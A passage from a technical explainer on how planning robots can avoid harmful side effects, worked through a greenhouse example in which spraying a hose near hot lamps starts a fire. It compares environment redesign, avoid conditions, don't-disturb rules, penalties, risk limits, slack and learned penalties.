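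If the model has a fluent for *fire* but doesn't list fire as an effect of spraying, the fluent is false in both predicted states, so the comparison counts it as a match.

### When fluents matter unequally

Divergence weights every fluent equally. Sikes calls this a limitation and suggests that future work should separate fluents that lead to hazards from those that don't. Equal weighting produces an odd result in the first table. A robot that takes the hose, fetches the pail and then sprays has a divergence of 4, while a robot that only takes the hose and sprays has a divergence of 5. Both start a fire, but the first scores better because it fetched a pail that nobody uses.

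A safe plan can score almost as badly as one that causes a fire. In the detailed model, the robot can let the lamps cool before it uses the hose, but the user didn't expect this precaution. The robot's final state therefore differs from the expected one on four fluents: *pail out*, *hose out*, *floor wet* and a new one, *lamps off*.

Weights fix both problems, as they did for counts of side effects. If *fire* has a weight of 100 and all other fluents have a weight of 1, the hose plan scores 104, the plan with the unused pail scores 103, and the plan with the cooled lamps still scores 4. For the user who thinks the hose is harmless, the plan that leaves the greenhouse burning scores 101 and the pail plan scores 3, so the pail plan is preferred. The compilation needs only a small change. The modeller multiplies the cost of comparing each fluent by its weight, and adds up the weights of the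 disagreements instead of counting them.

Someone still has to choose the weights. Hopkins's method in *Use of Minimal Abstraction to Address Goal Underspecification* instead computes which side effects are unavoidable and lets the user choose which ones to accept. This would suit the greenhouse well, because a person can reject a fire without first deciding how many wet floors would be equally bad.

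### When the user expects something unsafe

Sikes assumes that a robot will avoid unwanted side effects if it ends in the state the user expects. This is true for the greenhouse user, because the pail plan leaves the lamps whole, but an expected result can still be unsafe. Suppose an extension cable lies on the floor. A user who has always watered with a hose will expect a wet floor and may never have thought about the cable. The robot can then match the expected state exactly, with a divergence of 0, and leave a live cable in a puddle.

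In the opposite case, the robot's model is better than the user's. Suppose the lamps hang so low that a robot carrying a pail would knock one down, and the robot's model includes this but the user has overlooked it. A careful robot might water the plants with a small can instead. Its final state would then differ from the expected one on *pail out* and *can out*, so requiring a divergence of 0 would rule out the only plan that keeps the lamps intact.

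## Changing the environment so that the safe plan is chosen

An engineer who can't easily change the robot's software can still rearrange the greenhouse. Environment design means changing a robot's surroundings in advance so that it plans differently or does less harm. Sikes traces the idea to a 2008 study that used limited incentives to steer an agent's decisions. Most later research pursued what *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes as goal recognition design, which means arranging the surroundings so that an observer can quickly tell what an agent is trying to do. Sikes and colleagues instead use environment design to bring the robot's final state closer to the one the user expects.

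### Three changes to the greenhouse

The suggested changes to the greenhouse are moving the tools, removing the hose or covering the lamps. The table shows how each change affects the robot's plan and the lower and upper bounds on goal state divergence.

| Change | Robot's least-cost plan | Fire? | Bounds over all plans | Bounds over least-cost plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hose, cost 3 | yes | 0 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
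| Move the hose so that taking it costs 8 | pail, cost 9 | no | 0 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Remove the hose | pail, cost 9 | no | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Cover the lamps | hose, cost 3 | no | 0 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

After somebody moves the hose, using the pail costs only 1 less than using the hose, and that difference depends on where the robot starts. If the robot has just finished another job beside the hose, or a gardener has left the hose near the plants, using the hose may cost less than 7 again. The robot would then choose the hose, and the greenhouse would burn.

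Sikes also suggests putting the pail closer to the robot. Moving only the pail wouldn't be enough, because pouring alone costs 4, while the whole hose plan costs 3. Even a robot already holding the pail would put it down and take the hose. If somebody moves both tools, the robot will choose the pail when taking the hose costs over 2 more than fetching the pail.

With the hose gone, the robot can only do what the user expects, so both bounds are 0.

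Covering the lamps prevents the fire without changing the robot's plan. The robot still sprays, but the water no longer reaches the glass. The final state differs from the expected one on *pail out*, *hose out* and *floor wet*, which are all harmless here, so the divergence is 3. No plan causes a fire while the covers stay on, whereas a fire remains possible after somebody moves the hose. Moving the hose still scores better on the bounds over least-cost plans, with 0 compared with 3 for covering the lamps. Doing both would be safer still, since the robot would normally use the pail, and using the hose would not start a fire.

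### Choosing the cheapest acceptable change

Sikes and colleagues define the choice among such changes as a design problem with five parts:

⟨*M*ᴿ, *M*ᴴ, *U*, Λ, *C*⟩

*M*ᴿ is the robot's model and *M*ᴴ the user's. *U* is the set of available changes, Λ is a function that gives the new model after a set of changes, and *C* gives each change a cost. The costs of several changes add up. A solution is the set of changes ξ with the lowest total cost for which

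GD↓ ≤ ℓ and GD↑ ≤ *u*

Both bounds refer to the models after the changes. The designer is the person who chooses the limits ℓ and *u* and makes the changes before the robot starts.

Suppose it costs the designer 1 to move the hose, 2 to cover the lamps and 3 to remove the hose, and that ℓ is 0. If *u* is 5, the lowest-cost solution is to change nothing, because the original greenhouse already meets both limits, and the robot then burns the greenhouse down. If *u* is 3, the designer covers the lamps, and if *u* is 0, the designer removes the hose. The designer never moves the hose, whatever *u* is, because moving it doesn't affect the bounds over all plans. If the bounds are instead taken over least-cost plans and both limits are 0, moving the hose is the lowest-cost solution.

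A limit above 0 doesn't guarantee safety, because the definition doesn't specify which fluents may differ. For the user who thinks the hose is harmless, the least-cost upper bound is 2, so a designer who sets the limit at 3 would accept a burning greenhouse.

### How the algorithm searches

Sikes and colleagues wrote an algorithm for a narrower version of the problem, in which ℓ is 0, every change costs 1, and each change adds or removes a fact in the starting situation. They argue that such facts are usually the easiest for a designer to change, and that other changes can be rewritten in this form. For example, a modeller can add the fact "the lamps are covered", which is false at first, and let spraying break a lamp only while the lamps are uncovered.

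The algorithm works as follows:

1. The program allows one change.
2. A planner picks a change, then looks for a user's plan and a robot's plan that end in exactly the same state.
3. If it finds such a pair, the program calculates the upper bound for the changed environment. If this bound is within the limit *u*, the program returns the change and stops.
4. If the bound is too high, the program rules out that change and goes back to step 2.
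5. When no untested change allows a perfect match, the program allows two changes at once and repeats the search, then three, and so on.

Step 2 reuses the lower-bound compilation and adds a phase at the start in which the planner makes its changes. Each change uses up one of a fixed number of tokens. The planner has no disagreement actions, so it can complete the comparison only if every fluent matches. To rule out a rejected set of changes, the program adds a rule that makes the goal unreachable if the planner picks that set again.

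Suppose the greenhouse designer sets *u* to 0 and each change applies to both models. The planner might first try covering the lamps. A perfect match is possible, because the robot could still use the pail, but the upper bound is 3, so the planner rejects the change. It might then try moving the hose, which gives an upper bound of 5. Removing the hose gives an upper bound of 0, and the search ends. The perfect-match test excludes none of these three changes, because the pail plan works after each one. It would exclude removing the pail, which would leave the user's model without any plan.

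The worst-case check in step 3 therefore matters most for safety, and it may have to run many times. With 20 possible changes, there are 21,699 sets of one to five changes.

Sikes proves that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any set of changes it returns meets both limits, and complete, meaning that it finds an acceptable set if one exists. Because it tries smaller sets first, the set it returns has the fewest changes of any acceptable set. The proof works because the program never tests the same set twice, there are finitely many sets of each size, and the planner eventually finds any plan that exists. The proof covers only the models, so a hazard that both models leave out can remain. It also doesn't cover a planner that runs out of time. To confirm an upper bound of 0, the planner has to establish that no pair of plans disagrees anywhere, and a timeout doesn't establish that.

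The printed algorithm needs two corrections. It starts with one change without checking whether the environment is already acceptable, so it would rearrange a greenhouse that needed no changes. It also accepts a set of changes only if the upper bound equals *u*, although the definition allows a lower value. If *u* is 3, it would reject removing the hose because the resulting bound is 0.

A strict limit can prevent harm that the model doesn't represent. The greenhouse model with four fluents doesn't include the danger, but the hose plan still has a divergence of 3. With *u* at 0, the algorithm would therefore remove the hose and save the greenhouse. Covering the lamps wouldn't be an available change, because this model contains no lamps.

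### What the experiments measured

The researchers took five problems from each of the five competition domains and made five versions of the user's model for each problem, which gave 125 pairs of models. They chose problems with small starting situations to keep running times short. They set both limits to 0 and compared their algorithm with an exhaustive search that tried sets of possible changes one at a time. The table gives the range of average times across the five problems in each domain.

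| Domain | Algorithm, seconds | Exhaustive search, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 72–118 | 387–454 |
| Depot (moving and stacking crates) | 36–87 | 189–453 |
| Elevator | 3.7–4.1 | 18–20 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 30–33 | 48–50 |
| Zenotravel (flying passengers) | 5–10 | 24–41 |

The algorithm was about four to five times as fast in four domains but only about one and a half times as fast in Logistics. The likely reason is the worst-case check, which took 26 to 29 seconds there when the researchers ran it alone. Both methods need this check, so choosing changes more cleverly could reduce only the rest of the running time.

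The number of fluents doesn't predict the running time well. The largest Zenotravel problem has 95 fluents and took 10 seconds, while Depot problems with 94 fluents took about 86 seconds. Sikes and colleagues also tested a version in which the planner could mix the user's and the robot's actions freely. They report that keeping the user's actions first gave a small improvement, but in their averages the mixed version was faster on 20 of the 25 problems, usually by less than two seconds.

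The algorithm reached a perfect match in every domain, but this is weak evidence of safety because the researchers built the problems so that a solution existed. Each user's model lacked only five starting facts, and the algorithm could change the starting facts in either model, so restoring those five to the user's model was always enough. In practice, this would mean telling the user five things they didn't know and moving no objects.

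The researchers also rewrote the goals so that all plans for a problem would end in the same state. This made a worst-case divergence of 0 achievable, but it also removed the kind of omission that causes the greenhouse fire. A comparable greenhouse goal would require watered plants, intact lamps, a dry floor and a hose still in its place. The planner would then use the pail without any change to the greenhouse.

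A test in the thesis's appendix shows better how much a few changes can achieve. For each Elevator problem, Sikes made three new pairs of models by randomly adding and removing starting facts, without ensuring that a perfect match was possible. As the number of permitted changes rose from one to five, the best lower and upper bounds both fell, but they reached 0 for only one problem. Like the main experiments, this test measured divergence, not harm.

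### Letting people rearrange the surroundings

The algorithm needs the user's model but no further help from the user. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, instead relied on people to notice side effects missing from the robot's model. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug that its model doesn't include. A person can remove the rug or cover it with a protective sheet, and the robot can keep using the same model.

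The robot first plans for its task alone and shows the designer, usually the user, some examples of what it will do. The designer estimates a penalty *N* for the side effects. If the penalty is above a tolerance level, the designer picks the change ω with the greatest net benefit:

benefit(ω) = (*N* before − *N* after) − cost(ω)

The robot then plans again in the changed environment. The designer undoes the change if the robot can no longer finish its task within an agreed limit on extra cost, called the slack, or if the side effects haven't decreased. The robot and designer take turns until the penalty is acceptable or no remaining change is worth its cost.

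The designer calculates the penalty after a change by assuming the robot will keep its current plan. This favors covering hazards over moving tools. Suppose a fire has a penalty of 100, covering the lamps costs 2 and moving the hose costs 1. Covering the lamps has a benefit of 100 − 2 = 98. Moving the hose has a benefit of −1, because a robot that kept its plan would still fetch the hose and spray. The designer would therefore never try moving the hose, even though the robot would switch to the pail as soon as it planned again. Moving the hose would also require a slack of at least 6, because it would raise the cost of watering from 3 to 9, whereas covering the lamps requires none.

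Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a change policy-preserving if it affects only features that the robot's planning doesn't depend on. They prove that the robot's behaviour then stays the same, so the change can't interfere with the task. Such changes are useful for a robot that has already passed extensive testing, because a new plan might bring new problems.

The method was not designed for dangers like the greenhouse fire. The researchers assume that side effects are undesirable but not safety-critical, and they put completing the task ahead of avoiding side effects. If no available change to the environment prevents the damage, the robot still does the task in the least harmful arrangement the designer has found. That may be acceptable when the damage is a dirty rug, but the robot should stop when the damage would be a fire.

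To find out whether people would make such changes, the researchers ran two online surveys and analysed 180 valid responses to each. One described a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. About 74% of respondents said they would put up a protective sheet, and about 64% of those would pay $10 for it. The other described a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes. In that survey, 92.5% said they would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and about 62% of those would pay $50. These answers show willingness only in principle, because no respondent had to fit a sheet or put it up and take it down every time the robot cleaned.

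In a simulated room of 15 by 15 squares, the designer could choose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase into a corner. After seeing at most five examples of the robot's behaviour, the simulated designer found a change that avoided the side effects without altering the robot's plan. Considering only three varied changes worked about as well as considering all 24. Correcting the robot action by action was less effective. Unless the robot could generalise from the corrections, it often replaced a forbidden action with one that was just as bad, and the side effects didn't decrease.

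Shaping has another advantage when many robots share a place. In a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, filling one pothole helped every car that passed, whereas each car had to be corrected separately. Similarly, a greenhouse owner with ten robots would need only one set of lamp covers.

### The order of risk reduction in machine safety

Machine safety engineers consider safety measures in a fixed order. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers must first eliminate hazards through design, or minimise the risks where that is impossible. They must then add protective measures against the risks they can't eliminate, and finally inform users about any remaining risks. ISO, the international standards body, describes an "iterative three-step method" in its draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety.

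That revision has been slow. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports a negative vote on the second draft and a dispute over the term "tolerable risk", which the EU regulation doesn't use. According to DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), a new draft appeared in July 2026 and was open for comment until mid-September.

In the greenhouse, removing the hose comes first in this order. Replacing the hot lamps with a kind that splashes can't break would also eliminate the hazard, and the robot could then keep the hose. Covers are a protective measure, so they come next. A warning that the robot may use a hose comes last, but it could still be valuable because the user in the story didn't know the robot might do so. Where relevant, the regulation also requires autonomous machines to tell operators in an understandable way what they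 are going to do and why.

Moving the hose doesn't fit well into any of these steps. The hose and the hot lamps are both still there, with no barrier between them, and safety depends on the planner's costs. Moving the hose should therefore rank below covers, even though it is probably the easiest change to make.

In the design problem, Sikes and colleagues look for the lowest-cost changes that meet the limits, so they can choose a cover over removal when *u* is 3. Under the regulation's order of risk reduction, a manufacturer can't choose a guard over eliminating the hazard merely because the guard is cheaper. The regulation also defines risk by the probability and severity of an injury, neither of which affects goal state divergence.

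The comparison is limited because the regulation addresses manufacturers, who can change the robot itself, while the greenhouse designer changes the robot's surroundings. A manufacturer could, for example, fit a nozzle that can't spray as high as the lamps. ISO 10218-2 is closer to the greenhouse case because it covers the integration of industrial robots with the machines around them. ISO lists both robot manufacturers and the companies that install robots among the standard's intended users. But ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robotics* (2025) shows that the companion standard for the robots themselves excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it would not cover a household gardening robot.

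These rules also mainly cover harm to people. The EU regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and Genorma's *prEN ISO 12100* quotes the scope of the 2010 standard, which excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. A greenhouse fire counts as a hazard because it endangers anyone inside or nearby. If the robot only flooded the greenhouse and killed the plants, someone following the 2010 standard to the letter could leave that damage out of the assessment.

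### Lost usefulness and new hazards

Removing the hose adds 6 to the cost of every watering. If the costs are minutes and the robot waters once a day, that comes to about 36 hours a year. Covering the lamps adds nothing to the robot's cost, but if the covers have to come off after each watering to prevent overheating, somebody has to put them on and take them off every day. If this takes a person more than six minutes a day, it uses more time than the pail adds, and a person's time is usually worth more than a robot's. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest spreading the cost of a change over all the times the robot does the task. This favors one-time changes, such as replacing the lamps, over those that need daily work.

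Removing the hose also takes it away from a gardener who uses it to wash the floor, and it may have been the quickest way to put out a small fire in dry straw. The algorithm of Sikes and colleagues doesn't account for such losses unless somebody includes them in the cost of the change. Keeping the hose in a locked cupboard that people can open but the robot can't would leave it available to the gardener and still bring the upper bound down to 0.

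A change can also replace one hazard with another. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example that moving an unstable container may reduce one hazard but make a spill more likely. In the greenhouse, a hose moved to a new place could trip someone if it stretches across the path. Without the hose, the robot always carries a pail under the lamps, so it has more chances to knock a lamp down. Some rules in the EU regulation address this problem, for example by forbidding manufacturers to fit certain seat restraints if these would increase the risk. A designer should therefore add possible new hazards to the model and rerun the planner after each change, instead of checking only that the old hazard has gone.

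### Places that nobody can rearrange

Sikes says that environment design is often more useful in structured settings, where it is clearer which change will prevent which side effect. It is also easier when one owner controls the whole place. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention that Amazon covered skylights and redirected air conditioning in its warehouses to help its robots work better. A delivery robot's operator can't make such changes in a customer's home or on a public street. City authorities can fill potholes or lower speed limits, but these measures take time and money, and the operator can't order them.

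Even in a private greenhouse, a change may not last. A visitor can bring another hose, or somebody can forget to put the covers back on the lamps. If the robot's model still lists the lamps as covered, the planner will wrongly predict that spraying the hot, bare glass is safe. The robot or a person therefore has to check that the covers are on before each watering.

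## Adding constraints, penalties and questions to the planning problem

If nobody can rearrange the greenhouse, an engineer can still change the problem that the planner solves. The simplest addition is an avoid condition, which must stay false throughout the plan. The engineer has to know which outcome is unacceptable, but not how likely it is or how bad it would be. The model must still include that outcome among the effects of the actions that can cause it.

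### Forbidding the fire

Suppose the avoid condition is *fire*. The search begins as before and reaches the burning greenhouse by spraying, at cost 3, but the program now discards that state instead of returning it. It then tries the pail, discards a second burning state in which the robot has fetched both tools, and returns the pail plan at cost 9, which is 6 more than the cost of watering without the rule.

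Adding "no fire" to the goal would be weaker, because the planner would still accept a plan that starts a fire and puts it out.

An avoid condition can also combine fluents. A rule against a lamp that is both hot and wet would let the robot spray cold lamps. A rule against a wet floor would protect the greenhouse too, but it would stop the robot from using the hose even when the lamps were cold.

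*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studied how to plan efficiently under such rules. An engineer can use an ordinary planner by adding "there is no fire" to the goal and to the preconditions of every action. This is easy for a single fluent, but an avoid condition may be a long list of forbidden combinations, such as sets of roads of which a truck may use some but not all. Planners usually rewrite preconditions in a standard form before they search, and the rewritten version can grow exponentially with the length of the list. It was much faster to leave the actions unchanged and discard forbidden states during the search, as in the greenhouse example.

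Discarding forbidden states can still waste computation. Suppose the robot can't pick up the pail once it holds the hose. After it takes the hose, every way of watering the plants leads to a fire, although nothing is burning yet. In a large building, the program might try every route the robot could walk with the hose before ruling out the hose.

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore look for traps, which are sets of states from which the robot can't reach the goal without passing through a forbidden state. A set is a trap if every goal state in it is forbidden and every action that leads out of it starts or ends in a forbidden state. When the search reaches a dead end, the program identifies which fluents are enough to explain it and discards any later state that shares them. In the example, *hose out* together with dry plants would be enough.

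The researchers gave each method 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. The last row of the table shows their best method, which starts with a set of small traps and learns more during the search.

| Method | Least-cost plans found (573 tasks) | Proofs that no permitted plan exists (290 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rule to the goal and every action | 34 | 37 |
| Discard forbidden states | 192 | 83 |
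| Discard forbidden states and learn traps | 198 | 139 |

Learning traps hardly helped with finding plans, partly because three of the ten domains contained none of the states it looks for. It helped much more with proving tasks impossible. On one road-map task, it reduced the number of states examined by a factor of 36 million. Even so, the best method left 151 of the 290 impossible tasks undecided.

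### When no safe plan exists

If there is no pail, the robot can't water the plants without starting a fire, so the planner finds no plan under the avoid condition. Weld and Etzioni argue that an agent should then refuse the request, just as their software agent should leave the disk full if it could free space only by deleting valuable files.

A refusal is more useful if the robot gives a reason. The engineer can have the program rerun the planner without the avoid condition, just to see which plan it would return. It returns the hose plan, whose predicted final state includes a fire. The robot can then tell the user that it could water the plants only with the hose and that this would start a fire, and the user might bring back the pail.

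The results of Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that a planner will often run out of time before it proves that no safe plan exists. A robot should also treat an unfinished search as a refusal. A design that falls back on the plan made without the rule when time runs out would be dangerous.

Refusing also carries a risk, since the plants may die if nobody waters them. It is still the better default here because a person can water them by hand, whereas the damage from a greenhouse fire can't be undone.

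### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni proposed a slightly different kind of rule, a "don't disturb" condition that forbids the robot from making a true statement false. If the statement is already false when the robot receives its instruction, the robot doesn't have to correct it.

The difference matters when the greenhouse is already on fire. An avoid condition, as Steinmetz and colleagues define it, rules out every plan because the first state breaks it, so a robot with an extinguisher would do nothing. The constraint "don't disturb: there is no fire" would allow the same robot to put the fire out.

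"Don't disturb" rules also can't contradict each other. If one person wants the lamps always on and another wants them always off, no plan can satisfy both. But if the first only asks the robot not to turn the lamps off, and the second only asks it not to turn them on, it can satisfy both by leaving the lamps as they are.

Before Weld and Etzioni's planner adds an action to a plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each rule. If an effect would break a rule, the planner can respond in four ways.

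| Response | When it is available | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | A fire is already burning, so the planner doesn't count spraying as causing one |
| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition | The robot switches the lamps off and lets them cool before it sprays |
| Evade | The rule allows the effect if something else is true | The floor must stay dry unless the extension cable is unplugged, so the robot unplugs the cable first |
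| Refuse | Always | The planner rejects spraying and looks for another way to water the plants |

Confronting requires the detailed model, in which spraying causes a fire only if the lamps are hot. With the original model, the planner has to refuse spraying and use the pail.

Disavowing can go wrong if the fluents are too coarse. If *fire* is a single fluent, a small fire in a bin at the start would allow the robot to set the whole greenhouse alight. Separate fluents for fire in the bin and fire in the plants would prevent this.

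A "restore" condition is weaker. The robot may break it during the task but should undo the change by the end, for example by returning the pail to its shelf. Weld and Etzioni rank "don't disturb" above the user's goal and "restore" below it. A robot should therefore refuse to burn down the greenhouse, but it should still water the plants even if it cannot put the pail back.

Their planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds steps to clean up. This usually works because people can undo most everyday actions, and many places have the equipment to do so, such as a dishwasher. But the first plan may make a permanent mess even when another plan would make none. If "the lamp is whole" were only a "restore" condition, the planner could choose the hose, find no action that mends a lamp, and drop that part of the cleanup. The lamp, like anything else the robot can't repair, therefore needs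 a "don't disturb" rule.

Weld and Etzioni also considered robots that stop other people from breaking the rules. They expected users to find such robots extremely annoying, and a robot that doesn't know what people are trying to do might tidy up while people are still working.

### Requiring unlikely outcomes to be safe

An avoid condition in classical planning covers only the outcome that the model predicts, but spraying usually waters the plants and only sometimes breaks a lamp. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) extends the Tumato planner to handle actions with more than one possible outcome. The modeller gives each action one intended outcome and any number of alternative outcomes, without probabilities. The planner relies only on intended outcomes to reach the goal, but it allows an action only if all its listed outcomes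 are safe.

In the greenhouse, the intended outcome of spraying would be watered plants and a wet floor. An alternative outcome would also include the broken lamp and the fire. The planner would then forbid spraying whether a fire followed one time in ten or one time in a million. Considering both outcomes avoids the error of planning with only the most likely one.

Tumato works out in advance what the robot should do in every state, so the robot can continue after something unexpected happens. If Tumato can't find a suitable action for some state, it reports that state to the developer. Vermaelen and Holvoet illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares whose outer squares are unsafe, for example because they lie next to stairs. A robot that tries to move right may drift up or down. From some squares next to the edge, every move could end in an unsafe square, so no action is allowed there. The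 planner then finds no complete solution unless the developer adds assumptions that exclude those squares.

A robot carrying a pail could bump a lamp, and if the modeller lists this as an alternative outcome, the planner rules out the pail too and the plants stay dry. To get a usable plan, the modeller has to leave out outcomes that seem too unlikely to matter. The method avoids exact probabilities, but the modeller still has to judge roughly how likely each outcome is. Vermaelen and Holvoet say that a probabilistic model would be better for anyone who could estimate the probabilities accurately.

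### Charging for side effects

A penalty lets the planner weigh damage against effort instead of forbidding the damage. The designer then has to know how bad each outcome is in the same units as the action costs.

The simplest penalty adds a fixed amount *c* to a plan's cost for every side effect. The hose plan has four side effects and the pail plan has one, so their total costs are 3 + 4*c* and 9 + *c*. The planner chooses the pail only if *c* is greater than 2. If *c* is 1, the totals are 7 and 10, so the planner still chooses the hose and the greenhouse burns, even though the hose plan's total includes a penalty for the fire.

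No fixed charge works if the robot also has to move the four pots, because the pail plan then costs 9 + 5*c*, which is always more than 3 + 4*c*. As with the count of changed fluents, the designer has to value the fire separately. If the fire is the only thing charged for, its charge only has to exceed 6.

If the fire is uncertain, the planner can compare expected costs. For a fire with probability *p* and harm *H*, it chooses the hose when *pH* is below 6.

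| Probability of fire, *p* | Harm, *H* | Expected cost of the hose plan | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 8 | hose |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 13 | pail |
| 0.0005 | 10,000 | 8 | hose |

The choice depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well. Halving the estimate of *p* changes the plan, and few people could tell a probability of 0.001 from 0.0005 without thousands of trials.

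*H* is also easy to set too low. If the costs are in minutes and a minute of the robot's time is worth 10 cents, an *H* of 10,000 amounts to only $1,000. A greenhouse worth $20,000 would need an *H* of 200,000, even without counting harm to anyone inside, and the planner would then choose the pail unless *p* were below 0.00003.

A small risk also adds up over many waterings. With *p* = 0.001 and *H* = 5,000, the planner uses the hose every time. If the robot waters once a day, the chance of at least one fire within a year is about 31%. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable has probably set *H* too low.

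Penalties have an advantage over strict rules because they let the planner compare two plans that both carry some risk. Suppose the pail plan has a 0.0005 chance of knocking down a lamp and starting a fire. A rule against any possibility of fire would exclude both plans. With a penalty, if *p* = 0.001 for the hose and *H* = 10,000, the expected costs are 13 for the hose and 14 for the pail. The planner would choose the hose, even though it is twice as likely to start a fire, because it saves enough time. With *H* = 200,000, it would choose the pail by a wide margin.

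### Limiting the probability of harm

To set a limit on the probability of harm, the designer needs to know what risk is acceptable and how risky each action is, but not how large a penalty to assign to a fire. If the limit is 0.0005 per watering and spraying causes a fire with probability 0.001, the limit rules out the hose plan, however much time it saves.

People may find it easier to think about a yearly limit. If the owner accepts a 1% chance of fire per year and the robot waters daily, the limit per watering must be about 0.003%. A designer who applied the 1% to each watering would allow a fire roughly every hundred days.

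A limit does not make the planner reduce the risk further once a plan complies. If the limit were 0.002, the planner would use the hose even if the pail cost only slightly more.

Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, combine such limits with a limit on how much worse the robot may do its task. They sort side effects into categories, such as mild and severe, and give each category *c* its own limit α:

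Σₜ γᵗ Pr(*E*ₜ = *c*) ≤ α

Here *E*ₜ is the side effect at time *t*, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later events less weight. The sum is an expected frequency rather than a probability, but the two are equal if there is no discounting and the event can happen only once. Discounting is questionable for a fire, because with γ at 0.95, a fire a hundred steps from now would count for less than 1% as much as a fire now.

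Their formulation also allows the robot to choose its actions at random, so a plan can meet a risk limit on average while some waterings exceed it. Suppose the limit is 0.0005, the hose carries a risk of 0.001 and the pail carries none. Ignoring discounting, the lowest-cost way to comply is to choose between them at random before each watering, with equal probability. The average risk is then 0.0005 and the average cost is 6. An engineer who wants every watering to meet the limit has to require a fixed choice.

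### Giving the planner some slack

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a planner that limits the extra task cost it will accept to reduce side effects. This limit is called the slack. The planner first works out the lowest possible cost of the task. Then, among all the ways of doing the task that cost at most that much plus the slack, it chooses the one with the smallest penalty for side effects. The penalties only have to be comparable with each other, so no one has to convert dirt on a rug into seconds of task time.

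In the greenhouse, the pail plan needs a slack of 6, which is 200% of the lowest cost.

| Slack | Highest permitted cost | Least harmful plan available | Fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (15% of the lowest cost) | 3.45 | hose | yes |
| 2.4 (40% of the slack needed) | 5.4 | hose | yes |
| 5 | 8 | hose | yes |
| 6 | 9 | pail | no |

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient slack. It solves the problem once normally and once without any action that causes a negative side effect, then takes the difference between the two costs. The greenhouse task costs 3 normally and 9 without spraying, so the slack is 6. If the second problem has no solution, the algorithm returns infinity, meaning the robot can't do the task without some damage. The designer must choose carefully which side effects count as negative. If *pail out* counted, the algorithm would also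 remove fetching the pail, leaving no way to water.

The researchers tested the method in simulation on the box-pushing task and on a car that could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. When the damage was avoidable, the algorithm typically computed a slack of at most 15% of the task's cost. The greenhouse example requires a slack more than thirteen times that percentage. The researchers also tried using 40% to 100% of the computed slack. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the task's cost changed very little.

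That gradual improvement probably depends on having many routes, some of which avoid part of the damage. The greenhouse has no such intermediate options. Every slack below 6 leads to a fire, so a designer who raised the slack step by step would see no benefit until it reached 6.

When the damage was unavoidable, the researchers set the slack to 15% and let the robot do the least harmful version of the task. With that value in the greenhouse problem, the robot would burn down the greenhouse. Like environment shaping, the method puts the task first and isn't meant for safety-critical damage. In the formulation of Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, the greenhouse problem has no solution with a limit of 0 on fires and a slack of 5, so the robot would have to leave the plants dry and report the problem.

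Too much slack can also be wasteful, because the planner uses as much of it as it needs to reduce the penalty, however slightly. If the lamps were cold and the only damage were a wet floor with a small penalty, a slack of 6 would still make the robot take three times as long over every watering.

### Learning the penalty from people

Saisubramanian and colleagues don't assume that the designer knows the penalties. The robot collects feedback, trains a statistical model to predict the penalty of each action in each state, and plans again. They compared several kinds of feedback:

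- People give the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions.
- People approve or reject randomly chosen actions.
- A person watches the robot, stops it before a bad action and names a better one.
- A person demonstrates the whole task, and the robot treats every difference from its own behaviour as a mistake.
- The robot tries actions in a simulator that reports the penalties.

Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after about 500 answers. Corrections needed fewer examples, but someone had to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about situations the person never showed. They also led the robot to treat harmless alternatives as mistakes.

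The experiments also compared slack with an ordinary weighted penalty. With a penalty model learned from random questions, the weighted version did poorly no matter how many answers it had. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to the best possible result. So the weighted penalty seems more sensitive than slack to errors in what the robot has learned, at least in these two tasks.

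Learning from feedback works better for minor side effects, such as puddles, than for serious ones, such as fires. Somebody has to recognise the danger of fire before the robot sprays, or the robot will learn of it by destroying a greenhouse. Training in a simulator avoids that loss, but only if the developer already knew that water can break a hot lamp.

The robot must also be able to perceive what made an action bad. When the researchers removed the type of floor covering from its description of the box task, the robot could no longer learn properly where pushing was harmful. A greenhouse robot whose model doesn't include whether the lamps are hot would have the same difficulty. The user would reject spraying on some days and approve it on others, and the robot couldn't detect why.

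Some damage depends on a history of actions. A wooden bench can take one splash but will rot if it is soaked every day. Srivastava and colleagues handle such cases by learning from complete records of the robot's behaviour, each labelled with the resulting side effect. In their driving example, going fast through puddles counts as a mild side effect only if it makes up more than a quarter of the trip. The program learns a small state machine that tracks the relevant history, and the planner uses it to predict when the robot is about to exceed a limit. When data was limited, this method outperformed Saisubramanian and colleagues' earlier one in two simulated domains. People still have to supply the labels and choose the features the state machine can use, such as "puddle with pedestrians nearby".

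### Asking which things may change

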